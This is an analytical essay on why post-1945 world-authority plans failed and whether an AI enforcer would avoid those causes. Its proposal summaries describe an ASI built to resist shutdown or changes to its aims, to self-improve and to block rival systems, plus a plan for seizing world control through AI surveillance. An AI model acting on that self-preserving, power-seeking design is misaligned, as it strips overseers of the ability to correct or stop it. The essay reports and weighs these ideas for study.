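# Why World Government Failed, and Which of the Causes Would Apply to an AI Enforcer

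## What a security-only world authority is, and what an AI enforcer would be

World government means a single political authority over all of humanity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces the idea from ancient Chinese, Indian and Graeco-Roman thought through Dante, who wanted a universal monarch to judge quarrels between kings, to the reformers who revived it after the two world wars. Between 1945 and the early 1960s, governments and private citizens drew up plans for a much narrower body that would prevent war and leave nearly everything else to the existing states. No government carried out any of these plans. More recently, a few writers on artificial intelligence have proposed that an AI system do the enforcing. Whether that would help depends on whether the causes of the earlier failures would also apply to an AI system.

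### A world authority for security alone

A security-only authority is a world body whose sole power is to prevent war and mass destruction. States keep control of schools, family law, trade and the rest of government. In *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, Joseph Preston Baratta distinguishes these "minimalist" plans from "maximalist" ones. His minimalist example is *World Peace through World Law*, a 1958 book in which the American lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn rewrote the United Nations Charter to disarm every state. He classes as maximalist the 1948 draft world constitution by Robert Hutchins, chancellor of the University of Chicago, and other academics, who wanted the new government to secure justice as well as peace. The distinction is not quite firm, because Clark and Sohn also made their charter easier to amend so that the authority's powers could grow.

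Some plans were narrower still. Leland Goodrich's *The Amount of World Organization Necessary and Possible* (1946) counted as world government even an authority over atomic energy alone, such as the one the United States proposed to the United Nations that year in the Baruch Plan. Goodrich, a political scientist who had worked in the secretariat of the UN's founding conference, cared less about the range of subjects an authority covered than about its power to enforce decisions within that range. He argued that it would need to make, interpret and enforce its own laws, with its own courts, police it recruited directly, and the right to tax individuals. An authority that has to ask governments for men and money can act only when governments agree. He concluded from American experience that a central government does worst when it deals with states as such, and better the more it bypasses them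 and deals with individuals.

Clark and Sohn also proposed a monopoly of force, in which only one body has the right to use organised violence and the strength to prevail with it. A monopoly requires both, because a better-armed state can ignore a treaty that grants the right, and a conquering army can prevail without any right. Under their plan, as Baratta describes it, all national forces would disband in steps over ten years, until only a World Peace Force was armed. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* quotes Albert Einstein's similar call in 1946 for a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. Baratta expects that such a body would resort to force no more often than a democratic state does at home. Even so, and although its tasks would be few, it would have to be stronger than anyone else on earth.

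Collective security also promises joint action against aggressors, but under it states keep their armies. They agree to treat an attack on one of them as the concern of all. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre designed an early version in 1713, in which a permanent congress would settle disputes between the princes of Europe, and any prince who defied it would face the combined forces of the others. The League of Nations and the United Nations rest on the same principle.

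Under collective security, when a member invades its neighbour, every other government must decide whether to honour its promise. Doing so means risking its own soldiers' lives against an aggressor who still has an army and may be an ally or a trading partner. Under a security-only authority with a monopoly of force, the authority's own force acts without waiting for governments to decide, and the aggressor, at least in theory, has no army to resist it. Goodrich's description of the United Nations matches collective security in this respect. He called it an association of sovereign states under a treaty and wrote that it depends entirely on voluntary cooperation where the great powers are concerned.

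### The five usual causes of failure

Five causes usually appear in explanations of why the security-only plans came to nothing.

- Sovereignty: governments would not give up the right to arm themselves and to decide on war, and none would disarm before its rivals did.
- Soldiers: the authority would have to act through human troops, who might refuse an order to fight their own country or its friends.
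- Verification: inspectors could not be sure of finding every hidden weapon or forbidden workshop, so an honest state risked disarming alone.
- The veto: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could each block enforcement, including enforcement against themselves.
- Fear of tyranny: a body strong enough to stop any war would also be strong enough to oppress everyone, and nobody outside it could come to the rescue.

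These causes overlap. A government that cannot check whether its rival has disarmed has one more reason to guard its sovereignty. But each cause works through its own mechanism, so an AI enforcer might remove one without changing another.

### Three proposals for an AI enforcer

An AI enforcer is an AI system that would itself detect and stop breaches of a world security rule. Software that only helps human inspectors or generals does not count. Nobody has built an AI enforcer, but there is a small literature on the idea. The fullest descriptions are Ben Goertzel's "AI Nanny", Alexey Turchin's "AI Police" and Eric Neyman's "night watchman".

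In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Goertzel, an AI researcher and company founder, suggested a temporary guardian, which he called an AI Nanny. He was worried about technology more than about war between states, and he argued from five premises. The first was that nobody can practicably halt the advance of technology. The second was that, as technology advances, small groups can do greater damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. The third was that humans will become less and less able to monitor this and prevent disasters. The fourth was that an AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good "Singularity", the point at which machines far beyond human intelligence transform the world. The fifth, which he called a value judgement, was that a permanent or very long restraint on new technology would be undesirable. He called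 the other four likely but uncertain claims of fact.

The guardian would be an artificial general intelligence, a system able to reason across fields, and would be about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems across the world, control over many robots, and connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its designers would fix its goals in advance. It must not change those goals, raise its own intelligence quickly, or do what a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand, and it must stay open to thoughtful people who believe it has misread its instructions. It must also prevent technologies that threaten its mission and help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admitted was arbitrary, it must cede control to a more intelligent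 AI.

A body with orders to end scarcity goes far beyond security and is a world government of the maximalist kind. Only the preventive part of the AI Nanny resembles what Clark and Sohn had in mind. Goertzel saw two ways the system might be built. A single party might install it without asking anyone's permission, or the most powerful governments might cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He thought an open, international and democratic project would be safer. *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a later journal article, keeps the mildly superhuman intelligence and the surveillance but allows for a Nanny that forestalls the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the fifth premise of the year before.

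The weakest of the five premises is probably the fourth, that a Nanny is easier to build. According to an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI that reliably keeps to human values. Goertzel argued that the hardest part of Friendly AI is keeping a system's goals stable while it rewrites itself into something vastly more intelligent, which a Nanny would not do. This answers half of the objection, because a system that never changes its goals can still have badly stated ones. Goertzel granted that he had no perfect solution to that problem.

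Turchin, in *Narrow AI Nanny*, written around 2018, accepts the objection. He reasons that a superintelligent guardian would bring back every problem of controlling a superintelligence, so he proposes using narrow AI, software without general intelligence that applies large amounts of data and computing power to limited tasks. His "AI Police" would watch for forbidden AI research, and for biological and nuclear dangers, everywhere on earth. It would have instruments in every research centre with the relevant capability. It would also look for early signs of danger in people's behaviour, much as New Orleans police used Palantir software to identify possible offenders from their social networks. Turchin compares its work to what intelligence agencies already do, but without the gaps in their coverage.

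The likely builder, on this account, is the secret service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the American National Security Agency or the Chinese government. Such an agency has money, data and weapons, and it can absorb published AI research while publishing nothing in return. Turchin lays out four steps:

1. Gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take control of the world, and know that one has it.
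2. Use the advantage to take over.
3. Set up the AI Police.
4. Ban advanced AI research, or let it proceed slowly along some safe path.

The knowledge in the first step matters because a state that overrates its lead may start a world war. Turchin models this on Allied code-breaking in the Second World War. The Allies could read German messages and could infer that Germany had no equal machine, since it would otherwise have switched to harder codes. He adds that any such lead might last no more than a year.

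Turchin does not recommend this plan. He describes it as what a coldly rational actor would do and calls its execution potentially "both dangerous and immoral". He would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, though he thinks even the committee would need AI Police. He assumes that nobody will find a way to make a self-improving superintelligence safe, that states will probably not cooperate, and that narrow AI is advancing faster than general AI. The last assumption fit the field in 2018, but general-purpose language models have since made it much less plausible. In Turchin's design, the software finds the danger and a government decides what to do about it. People therefore stay in command, which matters for every cause of failure and puts the system at the edge of the definition of an AI enforcer.

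Neyman published his proposal in July 2025 as *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Neyman works on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and he wrote the post after a week's visit to Forethought, a research group. The term "night-watchman" comes from political theory. A night-watchman state, in the sense that the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized, only protects people from violence and theft and preserves its own monopoly on violence. Neyman applies the idea to the countries of the world instead of the citizens of one country.

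Neyman's proposal is the closest to a security-only authority. His night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would leave ordinary crime to national police. It would watch the world closely enough to do this and, Neyman hopes, no more closely. In his example, Russia prepares to invade Poland, and the system warns it that the attack cannot succeed. If Russia goes ahead, the system destroys the weapons without injuring anyone. The night watchman would also protect its own position by blocking or auditing the training of any rival superintelligence. It would resist attempts to shut it down or change its aims outside agreed procedures, which should require the consent of the world's major powers. It would keep improving itself, so that it could permit more capable AI systems elsewhere without losing its lead. Goertzel's Nanny, by contrast, is instructed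 not to keep improving itself.

Neyman then adds duties beyond keeping the peace. The system should stop premature claims to outer space, prevent lock-in (the fixing of a ruler or a set of values so firmly that later people cannot change it), and forbid underhanded tactics such as extortion in negotiations between states. One commenter under the post called such additions poison pills that no major power would accept. Another pointed out that even the core duty is hard to define, since it is unclear whether China would be invading Taiwan if it sent police officers there to make arrests. Whoever writes the specification, the written statement of what an AI enforcer must, may and may not do, would have to answer such questions in it.

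A leading state or a coalition would build the system, and Neyman thinks it could be the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China. He expects that the major powers could agree on a specification, provided they can verify that the builders trained the system on the agreed text. He imagines that several powers are racing towards superintelligence, conflict is rising, and the transition from human decision-making to superintelligence takes a year or two. He also assumes that the night watchman will be by far the most capable AI and, above all, that researchers have largely solved alignment. That is a lot to assume, as several commenters told him, and he is open about it. For a world that does not fully trust its AI systems, he suggests a conventional treaty under which each side checks how the other trains its models.

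Neyman also sketches several looser forms. An American and a Chinese watchman might each oversee the other side's bloc, or one system might decide on an action, another check that it is lawful and a third carry it out. A weaker watchman might rely on diplomacy alone. Every form is meant to be transitional, and countries would remain free to form a world government later if they did so without coercion.

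### A test for sorting the causes

Working out how an AI enforcer would affect a given cause of failure takes four steps. The first is to establish which step of which plan the cause blocked, and how. The second is to establish whether it acted during founding, when the authority had to be agreed and built, or during operation, when it had to work. An AI enforcer that works very well once installed will not remove a cause that prevented any treaty from being signed. The third step is to identify the human feature on which the cause depended, such as fatigue, fear, ambition or loyalty to a nation. The fourth, useful only after the other three, is to ask whether an AI enforcer lacks that feature.

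Four findings are possible. A cause is removed if the feature is absent and nothing takes its place, moved if it returns somewhere else or in another form, left if the machine makes no difference to it, and worsened if the machine makes it stronger. A cause that acted at both stages can get two different findings.

Human soldiers, for example, need monthly wages because they have to eat and most have families to support. If member governments fund the force, a government that dislikes an operation can withhold its share, and unpaid soldiers soon leave. This is a good reason to give a world authority the power to tax individuals, as Goodrich wanted. The need for pay therefore matters in operation, because it gives whoever pays the soldiers power over the force, and at founding, because it requires governments to accept a world tax on their own citizens.

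An AI enforcer has no family and draws no wage, but it needs chips, electricity, repairs, and whatever robots or weapons it acts through. Neyman says the founding powers might at first have to supply the night watchman with forces and resources, and suggests, without much confidence, that it might later support itself by earning money in the world economy. Until then, a government that hosts the data centres or supplies the power has leverage over it, as a paymaster has over troops. The finding for operation is therefore "moved", because the enforcer depends on a power supply instead of a payroll, while the finding for founding is "left", because governments still have to agree to fund the system or let it earn.

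The third step is the easiest to get wrong. Goertzel took it when critics asked why an AI Nanny would not make itself dictator. He replied that "power corrupts" is a statement about human psychology, not a general law of intelligent systems. That reply would be enough only if human psychology were the sole source of the danger, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would also tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel answered that this applies to systems competing with near equals, which a Nanny would not have. If he is wrong about that, removing human ambition would not remove the danger. The people around the machine also matter. Someone must write the specification, and in Turchin's version someone must also act on the AI Police's reports, so the same cause may be removed under one proposal and remain under another.

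## Why the plans of 1945 to 1962 failed

The United States presented the first official plan to the United Nations in June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima. It covered only atomic energy, but it would have created a body that owned the dangerous technology and ensured that any state that misused it was punished. Governments argued over the plan for two years and left a detailed record of which terms each refused. The American federalist movement of the late 1940s and a disarmament outline of 1962 show how broader plans fared.

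### What the Baruch Plan proposed

The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in Moscow in December 1945 to sponsor a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet side attached one condition, that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. Most members of the Assembly leaned towards the United States, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council, so it already had the power to block a plan when the first one was proposed.

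Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to American presidents since the First World War, presented the American proposal on 14 June 1946. He took most of it from the Acheson-Lilienthal report, written that spring for the State Department, which relied more on international ownership than on inspection. His speech, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces, called for an International Atomic Development Authority with different powers over different activities:

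- It would survey the world's uranium and thorium continuously and bring the supplies under its control.
- It would manage every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and own what the plant produced.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
- It would license and inspect the harmless uses, such as research reactors and radioactive tracers, and leave them to states and their citizens.

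Ownership was meant to make verification easier. If states may enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who finds an enrichment plant has to work out what it is for. Under Baruch's rule no state could run such a plant, so possessing one would be a clear violation (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Baruch still wanted free entry for the Authority's staff, whose ore surveys would also serve to search for secret mining. He also wanted the Authority to lead the world in atomic science, because a body that knew less than the states it watched could not recognise what they were hiding. Neyman's night watchman would likewise have to stay ahead of every rival AI system.

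The Authority would spread its plants around the world, so a government could seize the plant on its soil. Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but twelve months with a seized plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. Arms-control specialists call such a rapid move to build forbidden weapons a breakout.

Baruch argued that punishment had to be quick because the warning time would be short. He listed five kinds of offence, from possessing a bomb to obstructing the Authority's work, and wanted the treaty to fix the penalties in advance. A great power could veto any penalty, so he also demanded that no veto protect a state that broke the atomic treaty. He said he wanted to change the veto only in this field.

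Baruch added the demand himself. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who had applauded the speech were soon calling the veto clause "unrealistic" among themselves.

Baruch never said who would carry out the punishment. His Authority had managers, scientists and inspectors but no troops. The commission's final report went a little further, according to Kihss (1946) in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, published in the *New York Herald Tribune*. The Authority would report a serious violation to the treaty's members and to the UN, and a grave one might give states the right of self-defence under the Charter. National armies would then have had to do the fighting, much as under collective security. The plan did not address whether soldiers would obey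 a world authority.

### Who would give up what, and when

The United States intended to keep its bombs until the controls worked. Baruch offered to share some information during the talks and more once the treaty was in force, and to hand over control of American plants in stages fixed by the Authority's charter. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when an adequate system was operating, with penalties in place. Until then, other countries would be opening their mines and laboratories to inspectors while the United States still had an atomic arsenal. American officials wanted this sequence because they were demobilising their conventional forces quickly and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe.

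On 19 June, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order by proposing a ban that would take effect before any system of control. He read out a draft convention under which the signatories would never use atomic weapons, would stop producing them, and would destroy all stocks within three months (Australian Delegation, United Nations, 1946). A State Department telegram gives the same core terms (Smith, 1946). Each state would also have six months to pass its own laws with severe penalties for violations, according to a New Zealand newspaper report, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. A committee would study policing and sanctions.

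Under this convention the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone had agreed on how to check that others were not building one. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy. Each government had proposed a sequence in which the other would take the first risk. In the formal talks, the cause usually called sovereignty took the form of this disagreement over who would go first.

In a speech in February 1947, Gromyko defended banning atomic weapons before a system of control was ready (UN Security Council, *Security Council Official Records*, 1947). He said that the American proposals served one country's wish for a monopoly, and that no such monopoly could last. A full system of control would take time to design even if the work went smoothly, he argued, and that work could continue after the ban. States had already outlawed poison gas and germ warfare, he said, so they could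 outlaw atomic weapons too.

The comparison between an atomic ban and the ban on gas is weaker than it sounds, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession. Several states kept stocks so they could retaliate. An atomic ban was supposed to leave every state without the means to retaliate, so a state that hid a few bombs could have dictated terms to all the others. Baruch had also said in his speech that renunciation without guarantees had failed before. Still, Gromyko was right that the American sequence of steps set no date for the ban.

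When other delegates asked him to explain the Soviet plan, he replied that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to the press report *Atomic Energy Control*. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, to trace how the Soviet position then shifted. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that their position was weak because they seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and in November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

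By the end of December Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote, but he still insisted on keeping the veto over punishment and on banning the bomb before the controls were built. The Department of Energy's history overlooks this concession when it says that neither side showed any inclination to alter its position.

### The vote and its aftermath

On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none to adopt a report containing the American principles. The United States, Britain, France, China, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Egypt, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. A note on the text that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) republished confirms the date and the count. The Department of Energy's history gives 31 December, the date of the letter sending the report to the Security Council.

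Kihss was too optimistic when he called the vote a triumph for the American plan and described the veto over punishment as the only major point of difference. The commission could only make recommendations, which the Soviet Union could block in the Council. Even without a veto in the Council, a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The United States, which had written the plan, was the only one of the ten governments voting in favour that had bombs to give up.

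*Disarmament Negotiations*, a chronology that American officials compiled for the president, records how the talks then gradually ended. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an international control commission with limited rights of inspection, subject to the Council's veto. The atomic commission reaffirmed the American plan by ten votes to one that September, and in May 1948 it voted nine to two to adjourn indefinitely. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6 in November 1948. On 23 September 1949 President Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion.

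A month later a UN committee of six governments reported on why they had not agreed. It concluded that the majority put world security above sovereignty, while the Soviet Union put its sovereignty first. This was too generous to the majority, since the United States had also refused to give up its bombs except on its own conditions, but it was accurate about the Soviet Union. In October 1946 the Soviet diplomat A. A. Sobolev had told Franklin Lindsay, an aide to Baruch, that his country wanted to pursue its policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The Department of Energy's history calls the conversation one of the few recorded private exchanges of the negotiation.

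Fear of tyranny appeared only in a narrow form, as the Soviet fear of an authority that served the United States. Molotov condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly, and Soviet diplomats knew they would be in the minority on almost any international board. None of their recorded objections concerned an authority that escaped everyone's control and oppressed the United States as well.

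### The world federalists

Private campaigners wanted a much broader authority. In February 1947 five American groups merged into the United World Federalists, which sought a world government "With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War", in the words of its full name. This government would grow out of the United Nations, and its federal law would bind individuals as well as states. Yoder's *The United World Federalists* puts the group's membership at about 18,000 at the merger and 45,000 in 1949, in 720 local chapters. Baratta's history of the movement, *The Politics of World Federation*, gives the group a peak of 47,000 members and the whole movement 151,000 members in 22 countries in 1950. The American broadcaster Raymond Gram Swing had predicted that the United World Federalists alone would have 50 million.

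Public opinion looked more promising than the membership figures. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52 per cent of Americans wanted their country to join in abolishing national armed forces and leaving peacekeeping to an international police force, while 24 per cent were against. A Roper poll two years later found 63 per cent in favour of turning the UN into a strong federation. By 1948 sixteen state legislatures had passed resolutions of support, and that autumn Connecticut voters backed the idea by 130,548 to 11,467.

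In 1949, 111 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, co-sponsored HCR-64, a resolution declaring it the "sense of Congress" that developing the UN into a world federation should be the fundamental objective of American foreign policy. Twenty-two senators sponsored a similar text. Committees of both houses held hearings, but neither house passed it. The resolution would have committed nobody to anything even if it had passed, since it set no date and transferred no weapons. The polls have the same weakness. Americans could easily favour general disarmament in 1946 because no one was asking them to give up the bomb on a particular day or to let Soviet inspectors into Tennessee.

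The federalist movement declined quickly. Nationalist groups attacked the federalists as disloyal, and the federalists defended themselves by stressing how American they were. According to Yoder, an organisation that had regarded nationalism as the basic threat to humanity ended up recommending the UN as the best tool for restraining the Soviet Union. Cord Meyer, the organisation's first president, recounted in 1949 that Moscow radio had called him "the fig leaf of American imperialism". He joined the Central Intelligence Agency in 1951.

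### The disarmament outline of 1962

On 18 April 1962 the United States presented a plan for the disarmament of all states to an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva. No American government has come closer to what Clark and Sohn had in mind than in this plan, the *Outline of Basic Provisions of a Treaty on General and Complete Disarmament*. The two superpowers had agreed on a joint statement of principles the previous September, and the Soviet Union had submitted its own draft treaty in March. The American outline had three stages:

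1. Over three years, states would cut their major weapons by 30 per cent, and an international disarmament organisation would begin its inspections.
2. Over another three years, they would halve what remained, which would leave 35 per cent of the original stock. The UN would set up a Peace Force.
3. Over a final period still to be agreed, states would give up everything except what they needed for order at home and for their contributions to the Peace Force, which would grow until no state could challenge it.

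The 1946 disagreement over the order of steps returned. The Soviet draft would have abolished all foreign bases and all means of delivering nuclear weapons in its first stage. To the Americans, this meant giving up their deterrent and their position in Europe while a large Soviet army stood nearby. They proposed equal percentage cuts, which would have preserved their lead in nuclear weapons until late in the process, and the Soviet Union would not accept that. In September 1962 Gromyko, by then foreign minister, offered to let both sides keep a limited number of missiles into the second stage, but this did not settle the disagreement.

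Verification was a much more explicit obstacle than in 1946. The Soviet Union would let inspectors watch the destruction of weapons but would not let them count the weapons that remained, which it regarded as espionage. American negotiators replied that a count of destroyed weapons shows very little. If inspectors see a state destroy 300 missiles, they still do not know whether it has 700 left or 1,200. The veto also became an issue again, because the Soviet draft placed the international force under the Security Council.

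Neither draft became a treaty. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the two governments turned to smaller agreements, beginning in 1963 with an emergency communications link and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

### The dispute over what did the work

The most familiar explanation, given in Baratta's history, is that the wartime allies fell out and the Cold War left no room for federation. The Soviet archives support this for the atomic talks. According to Holloway, Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Stalin and Molotov may have followed the negotiations closely without wanting an agreement or thinking one possible, because they also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its monopoly, and a coherent counterproposal helped with that. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would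 not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin well understood that Truman would keep his. Gromyko's recollection, made in old age and taken here from a 2009 book, would be weak evidence by itself, but it fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time.

Yoder blames two things inside the United States, the hysterical nationalism usually called McCarthyism and a weakness in the federalists themselves. The federalists argued that world federation was the only alternative to suicide, he writes, and then settled for supporting the United Nations in the meantime. He thinks American liberals gave up their ideals as soon as they came under pressure because they did not really believe those ideals could survive it.

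This explanation accounts well for the movement's decline, but not for the failure of the plans. Senator Joseph McCarthy began his campaign in February 1950, three years after the Baruch Plan had become what the Department of Energy's history calls a "dead letter". Americans were suspicious of communism before McCarthy, but that suspicion had no part in Stalin's decision to build a bomb. A bolder and larger movement could have influenced only one of the two governments that mattered, the American one. Yoder concedes that the federalists could not control Soviet behaviour, and that nobody can document what would otherwise have happened.

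The realists, who see international politics as a struggle for power, thought world government was premature. *On Realism/Federalism* (Baratta 2019) takes as their spokesman the American diplomat George Kennan, who listed the belief in world law and world government among the errors of a "legalistic-moralistic approach" to foreign policy. The realists' underlying argument was that people accept a law they voted against when they feel they belong together with the majority that passed it. Humanity had no such feeling in the 1940s, so a world legislature would have had to choose between losing its authority and imposing it by force. Hans Morgenthau and E. H. Carr, both leading realists, accepted world government as the right eventual goal, but thought diplomacy would have to do until the peoples were ready.

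Federalists answered that institutions create communities, and that about thirty national federations have shown how. Baratta shares their hopes but concedes much to the realists. He now thinks common values are too incomplete to support a global legislature, and would begin with an advisory parliament attached to the UN.

The realist argument is stronger against a legislature with wide powers than against a security-only authority, which requires people to have much less in common. Ten governments as different as those of Egypt, China, Mexico and the Netherlands voted for an intrusive atomic authority in 1946, though most of them had little to lose by it. The Soviet Union, which had more to lose than any country except the United States, expected hostile states to outvote it permanently, and refused. Realists predicted this behaviour, but the early Cold War also explains it. The two explanations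 overlap, because the Cold War was itself a lack of community between the two powers whose consent was essential.

### When several causes are each enough

A failure can be overdetermined, which means that several causes were each sufficient to bring it about. If a traveller has no ticket and also arrives after the last train has left, buying him a ticket will not get him home. The historians in this dispute assume to some extent that a single cause was responsible. A historian could correctly show that one cause was enough to make the plans fail, and still be wrong to think that they would have succeeded without it.

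Imagining one obstacle gone and the rest unchanged helps test why the atomic talks failed. Baruch could realistically have dropped his demand about the veto, since American officials disagreed about it. But the Soviet Union would still have had to abandon its bomb programme and admit inspectors while the United States kept its arsenal, and what is known about Stalin's intentions suggests that he would have refused. After talking with Sobolev, Lindsay concluded that even if the Americans stopped making bombs as a gesture of good faith, the Russians would not accept any form of international inspection. His judgement rested on one conversation, but the Soviet bomb programme bears it out.

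Solving a single problem may do little to improve a plan's chance of success. Suppose a plan needs five independent conditions, each with an even chance of being met. Its chance of success is 1 in 32. An invention that guarantees one of the conditions raises that chance only to 1 in 16, and it makes no difference if one of the other conditions cannot be met.

In practice the conditions are not independent, and one invention, such as better inspection, could help with two causes at once. This is probably the best reason to hope that a new technology could make an old plan work. But such an invention would persuade only a government that would disarm if it felt safe, not one that wants the weapon for its own sake or, as Sobolev said of his government, wants to keep even honest outsiders off its territory.

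On this evidence, sovereignty was the decisive obstacle to founding a world authority. The Soviet Union would not give up the bomb it was building or submit to outside control, and neither it nor the United States would take the first risk. This was enough to stop the atomic plan in 1946, and much the same refusal stopped general disarmament in 1962. Whether the United States would have kept its offer is harder to judge. Baruch had made the offer subject to American constitutional processes, which required two thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and because the Soviet Union refused, the Senate never had to vote.

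Verification was a serious obstacle in 1962 and may have been enough on its own to make the plans fail. It mattered less in 1946 than the record of the debates suggests, because Moscow's main objection was to being inspected at all, not to the quality of the inspection. The veto took up more of the debate than any other subject, but removing it would probably have changed nothing, because a state could stay out by refusing to ratify the treaty. The veto would have mattered a great deal once an authority existed and had to punish a great power.

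The other two causes were never tested. The Baruch Plan included no troops, and the Peace Force proposed in 1962 was never formed, so no soldier ever had to choose between a world authority and his own country. No authority acquired enough power to tyrannise anyone, either. Both problems may still be serious, and an authority that had overcome the first three obstacles would have faced them next.

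## Soldiers who might not obey

The Peace Force that the United States proposed in 1962 might have had to act against the home countries of some of its soldiers, who might then have disobeyed. *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force* (Morgenthau, 1963) sets two tests for any police force. It must be reliable, which means that it is loyal to the political authorities and shares their conception of law and justice. It must also be effective, which means that it is strong enough to deal with the people most likely to break the law. A disloyal force cannot be effective however many men and weapons it has. The effectiveness of a world force would depend mainly on how the great powers were armed, and its reliability would depend on the people in it.

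The Holy Roman Empire raised its armies from contingents that its member states supplied. In 1757 it sent one against Frederick the Great's Prussia, itself a member. Many of the Protestant soldiers sympathised with Frederick, and he routed them and their French allies at Rossbach. Morgenthau cites several histories of the Empire and of Frederick.

### Divided loyalties

The simplest way to raise a world force is to borrow troops from governments. Time's *Freedom from Attack* compared this to borrowing money "on a demand note", a loan the lender can call in at any moment. A government that dislikes an operation can order its battalion home, and the battalion will go, because it still belongs to the national army. Albert Einstein saw the problem in 1932, when France proposed an international police force to the League of Nations. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter*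 (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) recounts that he welcomed the plan but objected to units that depended on their own governments, and wanted both the men and the officers to be international.

If the authority recruits its soldiers individually, no government can recall a unit, but each soldier still has a home country. Suppose the force orders a Brazilian pilot, who has sworn loyalty to the world authority, to bomb an illegal missile plant outside São Paulo. His parents live a few kilometres from the plant, his old friends will call him a traitor, and he will need a country to live in when his enlistment ends in three years. Under the Clark-Sohn plan his orders might be even harder to follow, because world courts could try heads of government, as Baratta notes, and a soldier like him might have to arrest one.

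The British psychiatrist Henry Dicks examined conflicts of this kind in *National Loyalty, Identity, and the International Soldier* (1963), which appeared in the same issue of *International Organization* as Morgenthau's essay. He started from the premise that no group can pursue its object effectively unless its members are reasonably free from crises of loyalty. On that view, the pilot's divided mind is a military problem even if he obeys in the end, because he may hesitate first. Lincoln Bloomfield, who edited the issue, suspected that the United States had proposed a world force without fully understanding what it implied. In his *Foreword* (1963), he included the kind of people who would serve in the force among the questions the proposal had left open.

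Dicks hoped for a force inspired by zeal for peace. He suggested two possible models, the French Foreign Legion and the Gurkhas, Nepalese soldiers who serve in the British and Indian armies. Charles Burton Marshall had examined the 1962 outline for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He valued Dicks's essay more than most of what he had read on the subject, but rejected both models in *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965). He thought the Gurkhas so plainly unsuitable that he gave no reasons. One reason is that Britain has not fought Nepal since 1816, so no Gurkha in its service has had to choose between the two countries.

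Marshall rejected the Legion mainly because it is French. Its soldiers undergo French indoctrination, speak French on operations and go where the French government sends them. When he wrote, all the senior officers and most of the company officers were French. The foreign recruits came mainly from European cultures close to French culture and usually expected French nationality at the end of their service. A legionnaire therefore exchanges one nation for another, which a soldier of a world force could not do.

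The Legion was not especially reliable either. Marshall described desertion as a perennial problem and said its soldiers tended to form gangs. Discipline was harsh for military offences and lenient for social ones, which he thought was usual in mercenary forces. That might work for fighting in remote regions but not for routine duty in cities, where a world force would presumably spend much of its time. In April 1961, a Legion parachute regiment joined the generals' revolt in Algiers. That year the French government decided to disband paratroop battalions because they were insubordinate and might mutiny.

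These details support a general argument that armies draw their cohesion from nations, and that military culture does not survive well without a national base. Marshall pointed out that military history is full of units that mutinied or stopped responding, so that the chain of command remained in place but nobody obeyed it. A reader of his draft asked whether armies of occupation already lived apart from any homeland. Marshall replied that occupying troops do not feel detached from home, even when their families live with them.

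All of his examples come from national armies, because hardly any other kind has existed, so they cannot show that a world force would never develop a loyalty of its own. The United States trains foreign soldiers to respect human rights and to obey civilian authorities. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce, 2022) reports a survey experiment with the Armed Forces of Liberia, which found that when these two norms conflicted, soldiers put loyalty to their unit, the military and their shared goals first. The effect was strongest among those with the most American training. Soldiers can evidently become attached to the institution they serve in, which gives some reason to think a world force might earn the same attachment. But Morgenthau's test requires loyalty to the political authorities, and a force loyal mainly to itself, like the French paratroopers of 1961, fails it.

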